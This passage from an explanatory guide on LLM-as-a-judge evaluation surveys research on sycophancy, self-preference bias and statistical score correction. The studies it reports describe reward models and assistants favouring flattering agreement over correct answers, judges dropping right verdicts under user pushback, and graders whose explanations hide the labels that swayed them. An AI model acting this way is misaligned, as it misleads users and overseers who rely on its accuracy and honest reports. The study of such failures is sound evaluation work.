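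In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Sharma and colleagues compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agreed convincingly. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had itself been trained partly on human comparisons. It scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

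The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the preference for sycophantic replies, because the bare correction gave no details while the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they were persuaded rather than pleased to be agreed with.

A reply can also be right to agree, as when the parent of the feverish toddler says that aspirin is dangerous for children. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model grader label whether each user's claim was valid, then score how far each reply agreed with it. The more agreeable reply was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters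 from five countries.

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, which may explain part of the difference, although the datasets also contain different conversations. A researcher can't assume that a preference for agreement found in one dataset will hold for another group of raters.

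Agreement seems to matter more when people rate advice about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Another 804 read a reply to an imagined conflict in which most people thought the user was wrong. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

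The sycophantic model also left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 25 and 10 per cent respectively in the live conversations. Nobody could establish who was right in those real conflicts. There was a clear consensus about who was right in the imagined ones, but people still rated replies that contradicted it higher.

The wording of the question matters, because asking only which assistant people prefer can mix up feeling understood with getting useful advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, where chance would give a third. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to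 say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings were highest for neutral or mildly affirming replies and fell as replies became more critical or more sycophantic.

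Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default had no extra instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default.

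On factual questions where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. But the people in the study never saw those questions. They discussed topics such as a four-day working week, so their ratings show that they disliked the accuracy-first version's manner, not necessarily that they disliked correct answers. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

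These results suggest that people penalise criticism more than they reward flattery. A team could measure satisfaction and mistake it for accuracy. It is safer to ask users whether they liked the reply and have someone with no stake in the conversation check whether it was right.

### Graders that follow their user's opinion

A model grader can reward a reply for agreeing with the person in the conversation, as human raters do. It can also give the verdict that the researcher seems to want. These faults need different tests because the first is a response to an opinion in the conversation being judged, and the second is a response to an opinion in the researcher's request for a verdict.

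A rubric can lead a grader to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on verdicts from rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with models trained on rubrics that downplayed them. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values had raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The team had searched for values likely to cause this problem, and among randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Still, a rubric that awards points for supportiveness should probably also award points for correcting the user's mistakes.

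Sharma and colleagues tested for preference for agreement by asking five AI assistants for feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The feedback was more positive when the user added "I really like the argument" or claimed to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it, although the argument was the same. All five assistants date from 2023, but their task was much like that of a model grader today.

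*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether models keep a yes-or-no verdict when a user disagrees. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and the user then claimed the opposite of whatever the model had said. The models abandoned a correct verdict in 13 to 27.5 per cent of trials, depending on the model. On average, they changed from right to wrong about three times as often as from wrong to right.

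The size of this effect is uncertain. The reported changes of verdict imply that accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but the reported fall was 6.3. The models are also fairly old, and spotting fake reviews is hard enough that people barely beat chance.

Even the neutral question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of the verdicts. A researcher who asks it only after unwelcome verdicts could therefore shift the average toward the result they want without stating a preference. If researchers ask a judge to reconsider, they should do so for every output or for a random sample.

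### Cues that the explanation leaves out

A grader's explanations may not reveal what influenced its judgment. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of them, but the researchers labelled each one as coming from a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

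GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to an everyday question 72 per cent of the time when the first was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, but only 42 per cent of the time when the labels were reversed. Source labels also affected Gemini's choices. It chose the first story in 83 per cent of pairs when the first was labelled as written by a human and the second by a language model, and in 61 per cent when those labels were reversed.

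No explanation in any condition mentioned a label, and the graders instead gave reasons such as clarity and completeness. A date can be a legitimate reason to distrust an answer about science, but a grader that uses the date should mention it in its explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a broader study of such cues, similarly concludes that graders often make consistent decisions for reasons they don't acknowledge.

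Each test used only 100 pairs, so some of the smaller shifts, of 3 or 4 points, could be due to chance. Marioriyad and colleagues reported the difference between the two selection rates, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as with presentation order.

### Reversing the reader's opinion

The basic test for agreement bias keeps the answer the same and reverses the opinion the reader states. Suppose a judge gives scores out of 10 to two replies to the parent of the feverish toddler. The parent says aspirin is safe for children in one version of the conversation and dangerous in the other.

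| Reply | Parent thinks aspirin is safe | Parent thinks aspirin is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not give her aspirin" | 7 | 9 |
| "Half an aspirin is fine" | 4 | 2 |

The replies that agree with the parent average 6.5, and those that disagree average 4.5. Each reply appears once in each group, so the 2-point difference cannot come from the quality of the replies. The judge also ranks the correct reply first in both versions, so checking its accuracy on these pairs would not have revealed the bias.

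A team can test whether a grader follows the researcher's opinion by adding that opinion to the grading request and leaving the conversation unchanged. One version might include "I think this reply is excellent" and another "I think this reply is poor". Subtler cues are also worth testing, such as calling one system "baseline" and the other "improved".

The claims should be clearly true or false, because agreeing with a preference is not a fault. For example, if someone says they dislike running, a good exercise plan will take that into account. The reply must also make sense in both versions, which rules out openings like "You're right".

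Since a team can't reverse a human rater's opinion on demand, it can ask raters for their opinions first, then randomly assign each person a reply that supports or opposes their view. If each reply gets higher ratings from people who share its view than from people who don't, the team can estimate how much of the score comes from agreement.

### Why a model might choose its own answer

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more strongly. They proposed an influential explanation, that recognition partly causes this self-preference.

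A model judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. If a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's in 90 per cent of comparisons, the strong model should choose its own answers 90 per cent of the time. A raw count of how often a model chooses its own answers is therefore weak evidence about bias.

A judge may choose its own wrong answer without recognising it as its own. A reader commenting on a forum page about Panickssery's paper explains why. To assess an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself, and two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than runs of different models. A model that wrote that children can take aspirin will probably also judge that claim to be correct. It would then favour any reply that recommended aspirin, whoever wrote it.

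*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports one of the largest effects, but these explanations make it hard to interpret. The study ran 8,000 blind comparisons of word definitions from five established dictionaries and four language models, with the same four models as judges. The largest self-preference was 73.3 percentage points. But the models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries', and a judge that rated short definitions as clearer would choose them for that reason. A gap this large deserves investigation, but it does not measure bias unless someone has separately established which definitions are better.

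### Using another model's mistake as the baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use answers of known quality to separate these causes. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let $p_b$ be how often the judge chooses its own answer when it is better, and $p_w$ how often it does so when it is worse. The excess share of wins that the judge gives itself is

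$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,p_w - a\,(1-p_b)$$

Suppose a judge and a rival answer 200 maths questions, and each is right on the 100 that the other gets wrong. The judge chooses its own answer on 90 of the 100 questions it got right. It also chooses its own answer on 50 of the 100 it got wrong, because it is little better at judging those questions than at answering them. It therefore gives itself 140 wins out of 200, or 70 per cent, when it deserves 50 per cent. The formula gives the same 20-point excess: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

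To find out whether authorship matters, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. For each question $x$ they calculate

$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge chooses the first answer listed, $o_J$ is its own wrong answer, $o_K$ is the other model's wrong answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that both compete against. If the judge in the example also chooses the other model's wrong answers half the time, the average difference is zero. It is then bad at judging these questions, but shows no special preference for itself.

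The team applied this baseline to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. When they re-ran Panickssery's test on two sets of news summaries, the self-preference disappeared. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on GPT-5 being right.

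Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The comparison covers only 58 questions, but several other large models showed a similar gap.

A judge with no special preference for its own work can still skew a comparison between systems. In the example, the judge gives itself 70 per cent of the wins because its own mistakes always fall on questions it judges poorly, while many of its rival's mistakes fall on questions the judge answers correctly. A leaderboard would be unfair to the rival even if the judge could not identify its own answers.

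### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before the judging began. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 questions. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders.

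The team measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. For LongCat-Flash-Chat the rates were 74.1 and 43.4 per cent, a self-preference of 31 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they were 19.3 and 42.2 per cent, so it favoured other models by 23 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little preference either way.

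The subtraction corrects for a judge's consistency, but probably not for its preferences in style. A preference for long answers averages out in the comparisons without the judge's own work, because either answer can be the designated one, but not when the judge's own answer is usually the longer one. The negative result for Claude could mean that it prefers a style it does not use.

The definition of equal quality is also fairly loose. The two graders' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and on deliberately difficult cases their judgements of whether answers were equal in quality matched those of human experts 79.8 per cent of the time. If both graders undervalue something that LongCat does well, LongCat's accurate view of its own work will look like bias. The study gives good evidence that models differ in how they treat their own answers, but weaker evidence about why they differ.

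### What labels do when there is no style to recognise

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. Nobody turned the elements into stories, so no model could recognise its own writing style. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria.

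Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also gave its selections high scores. After the team used a regression to adjust for each judge's harshness and the quality of each model's selections, self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores.

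Researchers can get the answer they want by choosing which judges to exclude, so the team also fitted a model that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. They found no significant self-preference on average, but large differences between judges. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that some models favour themselves and others are biased against themselves.

In a second experiment, the judges saw each selection labelled, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of which model had made it. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

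The team repeated the label test on 90 research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility. Labels can therefore change a judge's scores even when the text is the same. The blind result supports a narrower conclusion, because a list of story elements gives a judge much less to recognise than a page of its own writing.

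### Changing the wording

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether recognition matters in ordinary text. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each model gave an answer and a short reason. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right, and found that judges were more likely to favour answers they identified as their own in a separate test.

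The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting those that were wrong. Kimi K2, for example, chose the correct rival answer 32.2 per cent of the time, up from 28.8 per cent. The edits affected judges much less when they had written neither answer, and human raters saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that wording has some influence on judges' choices, since the edits did not change their mistaken beliefs about the passage.

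Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected a larger drop in self-preference, but it rose. Without a difference in style, judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with and treat it as their own. A judge can favor its own answer because of the wording or because it agrees with the content, and paraphrasing removes only the difference in wording.

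This helps to reconcile Mahbub and Feng's findings with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who ran their baseline on the same type of question. The baseline cut Llama 4 Scout's measured self-preference from 35.3 to 6.5 points. One would expect a small remainder if most of these errors come from the judge getting the question wrong again and a few come from recognising the text.

The designs differ in what they can rule out:

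| Design | What it rules out | What may still be mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a judge chooses itself, as Piaget and colleagues did | The effect of visible labels | Better answers, repeated mistakes and taste |
| Use only cases where ground truth shows that the judge's answer is wrong | Credit for better answers | Repeated mistakes and taste |
| Swap in another model's wrong answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did | Most of the effect of hard questions | Differences between the two wrong answers |
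| Match answers by quality, as Yang and colleagues did | Large differences in quality | The errors and tastes of whoever set the quality |
| Keep the text and change the label, as Chae and colleagues did | Every difference in the text | Whether the judge recognises unlabelled work |

If a team has ground truth for some questions, the most informative test is to swap in another model's wrong answer. The label test works for any task, even when nobody knows the right answer, but it measures only the effect of telling the judge who the author is.

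### Remedies and their limits

Hiding authorship takes very little effort. Before grading, the team should remove model names, dates, labels, and phrases in which a model identifies itself. Starting a new conversation for grading also helps, because a grader that has just written the answer in the same conversation can identify it as its own without a label.

Replacing a few words can help a little more. After the change, Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer in more than two-thirds of the cases that Mahbub and Feng counted. Overall accuracy, which also includes cases where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine models and fell for three. A team that uses this method should therefore check its effect both when the judge's own answer is wrong and when it is right.

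Judging one criterion at a time also seems to reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had the most biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut the measured bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

Using a grader from another company removes literal self-preference, but the grader may still favour models related or similar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which graders favoured models from their own family, even with rubrics, and models that behaved similarly to them. The Decoder describes research in which model graders tended to favour models that made errors similar to their own.

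Which company made each model is therefore a rough guide to independence. Comparing the models' mistakes on questions with ground truth is a better test. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 per cent of the questions. If both are wrong on 12 per cent, and usually give the same wrong answer, the first is a poor choice to judge the second.

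Panels reduce the influence of any one grader, but the members' biases may not cancel out. Yang and colleagues found biases ranging from 31 points in a model's own favour to 23 points against it, so a panel that includes every competitor would help some and harm others. The team can exclude each grader from comparisons that involve its own model. With absolute scores, however, different panels then score different models, and a model gains an advantage when its harshest grader is excluded. The team then has to adjust for how harsh each grader is, as Chae and colleagues did.

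A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared graders' and people's verbosity ratings of the same text samples. The graders' ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. The graders' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match how that model described itself, while human ratings did not.

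Human spot checks can reveal such shared biases. Epoch AI's hand grading, for example, showed that models preferred their own output to better human work. Reviewers should judge a random sample of pairs without knowing who wrote each answer or which one the grader chose. The team can then compare how often the grader agrees with the reviewers when they prefer its own model's answer and when they prefer the rival's. In the maths example, the grader would agree 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

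Checking only the grader's votes for its own model and counting how many the reviewers overturn can mislead, because a weak model's wins will contain more mistakes even if the grader is fair. Grouping the pairs by the reviewers' verdict avoids this problem. As with sensitivity and specificity, each group has to be large enough to give a reliable rate.

The reviewers can also be biased toward agreement. They should not be the users whose opinions the replies discuss, and they need time to look up facts, which Sharma and colleagues did not allow their crowd workers to do. The team should also not tell the reviewers which system it hopes will win.

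## Correcting the score and stating its uncertainty

Human labels can correct a judge's score as well as check it. A judge that passes 66 per cent of a system's replies has probably passed some bad ones and failed some good ones. A calibration set of human-labelled replies shows how often the judge makes each mistake, which is enough to estimate the share of replies that are actually good.

Suppose System A writes 1,000 replies, of which 600 are good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so it passes 540 of the good replies and 120 of the 400 bad ones. That makes 660, or 66 per cent. In general, if $\theta$ is the true rate of good replies and $p$ is the rate at which the judge passes them,

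$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For System A this is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60 per cent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

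The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. The judge also scales real differences by J, so if a new version of System A were 10 points better, its score from this judge would rise by only 6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With these error rates, a judge overstates any system whose true rate is below 75 per cent and understates any system above it.

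The formula corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. It implies that 120 of the 660 passed replies are bad, but doesn't show which ones.

### Why each system needs its own error rates

The same judge passes 69 per cent of System B's replies, three points more than for System A. But B's wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.60. B's corrected rate is 0.29 / 0.50, or 58 per cent, which puts it below A.

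A team might save money by measuring the judge's error rates on A's replies and applying them to B. That would give B a corrected rate of 0.39 / 0.60, or 65 per cent, and widen its false lead from three points to five.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

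Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. A large difference is strong evidence that the judge's error rates differ between the systems, but a small one is only weak evidence that they match. If the judge's specificity were 5 points lower on B than on A and its sensitivity 5 points higher, J would be the same for both, yet using A's rates to correct B's score would overstate it by about 8 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer.

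High overall agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with ground truth on 90 per cent of outputs can misstate a system's score by 10 points in either direction. A and B are two points apart, so the judge would have to agree with ground truth on more than 99 per cent of each system's outputs to guarantee the right order.

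### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. It takes the judge's average over a large set of outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of outputs with only a verdict, and $n$ is the number with both. Suppose a team has 1,000 judged replies from System A and 200 others that people have also labelled. On average, people will pass 120 of the 200 (60%) and the judge will pass 132 (66%). The judge's mean error is 6 percentage points, and subtracting it from the judge's 66% pass rate gives a corrected rate of 60%. The formula also works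 for scores out of 10, which have no sensitivity or specificity.

The estimate has two sources of random error, one for each set:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y - y)}{n}$$

The first term is 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000, or about 0.00022. The second is the variance of the judge's error divided by 200. The judge wrongly passes 12 per cent of all replies and wrongly fails 6 per cent, so that variance is 0.18 − 0.06², or about 0.176, and the second term is about 0.00088. The square root of the total is a standard error of 3.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts barely reduces it.

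The sensitivity-specificity formula does worse. Its standard error here is about 5.0 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, because it divides all the random error by a J of 0.60. A team would get a more precise estimate by discarding the judge's verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity-specificity formula unless the judge is perfect.

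A tuned version gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{large}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{cal}})$$

The tuned estimate starts from the average human label in the calibration set, $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$, and adjusts for luck in which outputs people labelled. If the judge passes 70 per cent of the calibration set but 66 per cent of the large set, the calibration set probably contains too many good replies. The adjustment is this 4-point gap multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The best weight for System A is about 0.53, so the estimate would fall by about 2 points. With a weight of 0, the judge has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method.

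Tuning lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, the same as about 295 human labels would give on their own. Judging an unlimited number of further replies would raise that equivalent to only about 325 labels. At two minutes a label, not having to collect the 95 extra labels saves a little over three hours of work.

Real judges can save even less human labelling. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated a random tenth of the votes as known and estimated the win rate with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals nearly always had at least the right coverage, but they were wide. At the 90 per cent level, they spanned 76 to 96 points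 for the sensitivity-specificity formula, 35 to 44 for untuned prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for the tuned version. The judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing, since a standard interval from the 40 to 50 human votes alone would span about 25 points.

With 200 labels and 1,000 judged replies per system, the tuned method estimates the 2-point difference between A and B with a standard error of about 4 points. To establish that A is better, the team would need roughly 17 times as much data, or about 3,400 labels per system. Having both systems answer the same questions and comparing them question by question would reduce the amount needed somewhat. Adding only judged replies and trusting the raw scores would be worse than doing nothing, because with 10,000 replies per system, B's false lead would be more than four standard errors.

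### At most twice the data

The ceiling on what a judge can add depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. For System A, $\rho^2$ is 0.385 and the ceiling is 1.63, which is how 200 labels become 325. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this when people label a random sample and all verdicts are yes or no.

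The main theorem in "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data" shows that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when a judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it evaluates. Adding such a judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of ground-truth labels.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system writes 1,000 replies and only 10 are bad. The judge catches all 10 but also fails 10 good ones. Its verdicts are correct for 99 per cent of replies, which is also the share of replies that are good. But half of the replies it fails are good, so someone still has to read a sample of them to estimate how many are bad. Even for a judge this accurate, the ceiling is 1.98.

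System A does not meet the theorem's condition, because the judge marks 82 per cent of A's replies correctly, while A is right on only 60 per cent. A judge more accurate than the system can exceed the factor of two but is not guaranteed to.

The condition will often hold for frontier models, because a newly released model may well be better than every model available to judge it, at least on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. Uncorrected scores are especially misleading in this case. Suppose several strong models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each additional right answer disagrees with the judge's, so the judge ranks these models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

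Dorner and colleagues also estimated the ceiling on real benchmarks. On MMLU and MT-Bench it stayed below two, even with GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts raised the ceiling, but not to two for frontier models. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge and any system that meet its condition, including crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they rate.

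A judge can exceed this limit if its task is easier than the system's. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four, instead of two. Showing the judge evidence or a worked solution may therefore reduce that number more than any improvement in the statistics.

### Which correction to use

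The standard errors in this table are for System A, with 1,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones.

| Method | Standard error | When it is biased | When it is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rate | 1.5 points | Almost always (by 6 points here) | Rarely, so the wrong answer looks precise |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | The labelled outputs are not a representative sample | Few labels |
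| Sensitivity-specificity formula | 5.0 points | The judge's error rates differ between the two sets; also with very few labels | J is near 0, or few good or few bad outputs have labels |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points | The judge's average error differs between the two sets | Few labels or a poor judge |
| Tuned version | 2.9 points | The labelled outputs are not a representative sample | Too few labels to estimate the weight |

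Chen and colleagues recommend the tuned method, while Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity-specificity formula. They disagree mainly because they assume different calibration sets. Suppose a team deliberately labels equal numbers of good and bad replies from System A. The judge's mean error on that set would be 10 points instead of 6, and prediction-powered inference would give 56 per cent. The sensitivity-specificity formula would still give 60 per cent, because the share of good replies in the set does not affect how often the judge is right about good replies or about bad ones.

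Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the calibration set's true rate ranged from 25 to 75 per cent while the test set's stayed at 50. Only their formula remained unbiased. But the simulations held the judge's error rates constant, an assumption that failed badly on Fiedler's biology questions. If a team can label a random sample of the outputs it is scoring, the tuned method is the better choice. The older formula suits a fixed or balanced calibration set, provided the team has checked the judge's error rates on each system.

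Sometimes the team should use human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when their formula beats that option, assuming the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

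When labels are scarce, a team can also restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a limited range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a 75 per cent interval calculated from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or by up to about 30 per cent when outputs were grouped by the judge's confidence and each group was handled separately. The restriction introduces a small bias. If a team instead fixes the error rates at wrong values, the bias remains however much data it collects. When bad outputs are rare, most of that bias comes from using the wrong rate for how often the judge fails good outputs.

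### How few labels are too few

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for each system or condition and recommends at least 30. Chen and colleagues' simulations also support collecting more than the minimum, since the sensitivity-specificity formula was noticeably biased with about 20 labels.

These minimums keep the method from failing, but they do not make its estimate precise. With 30 labels and 1,000 judged replies, System A's tuned estimate would have a margin of error of about ±14 points. Measuring rare failures requires even more labels. If 5 per cent of outputs are bad, a random sample of 30 has about a one in five chance of containing none.

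Perfect agreement on a small sample can also be misleading. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the correction is zero and the method assumes the judge never errs. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each condition, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but stops the interval from being too narrow.

Before collecting labels, a team can work out what they will be worth:

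$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ includes the labelled items, and the team has to guess $\rho^2$ from earlier work with a similar judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. System A's judge, at 0.385, is just below the recommended level. The right threshold depends on what a label costs, since avoiding 95 labels saves more money when the labellers are surgeons than when they are students.

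### What to report

Model scores still need correction when kappa is good. Arawjo averaged six model graders' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, kappa with human raters was 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. The uncorrected model scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The model graders had rated one topic about 0.15 points too high and another slightly too low.

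Prediction-powered inference removed the false finding. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each time choosing at random which essays had labels, and found a difference between topics in only 3.7 per cent of the runs. In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests produced the most false findings when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks significant when a judge has little random error.

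For System A, a team might write: "The judge passed 66 per cent of 1,000 replies. After correction with 200 randomly chosen, human-labelled replies, the estimate is 60 per cent (95 per cent interval, 54 to 66)." Combining the checklists by Fiedler and Arawjo, the team should also report:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- who labelled the replies, how often they agreed, and how the team chose which replies to label
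- the correction method, and whether the interval covers random error in both the judged and the labelled replies
- sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and the effective number of labels
- whether anyone adjusted the judge's prompt after seeing the labels used for the correction

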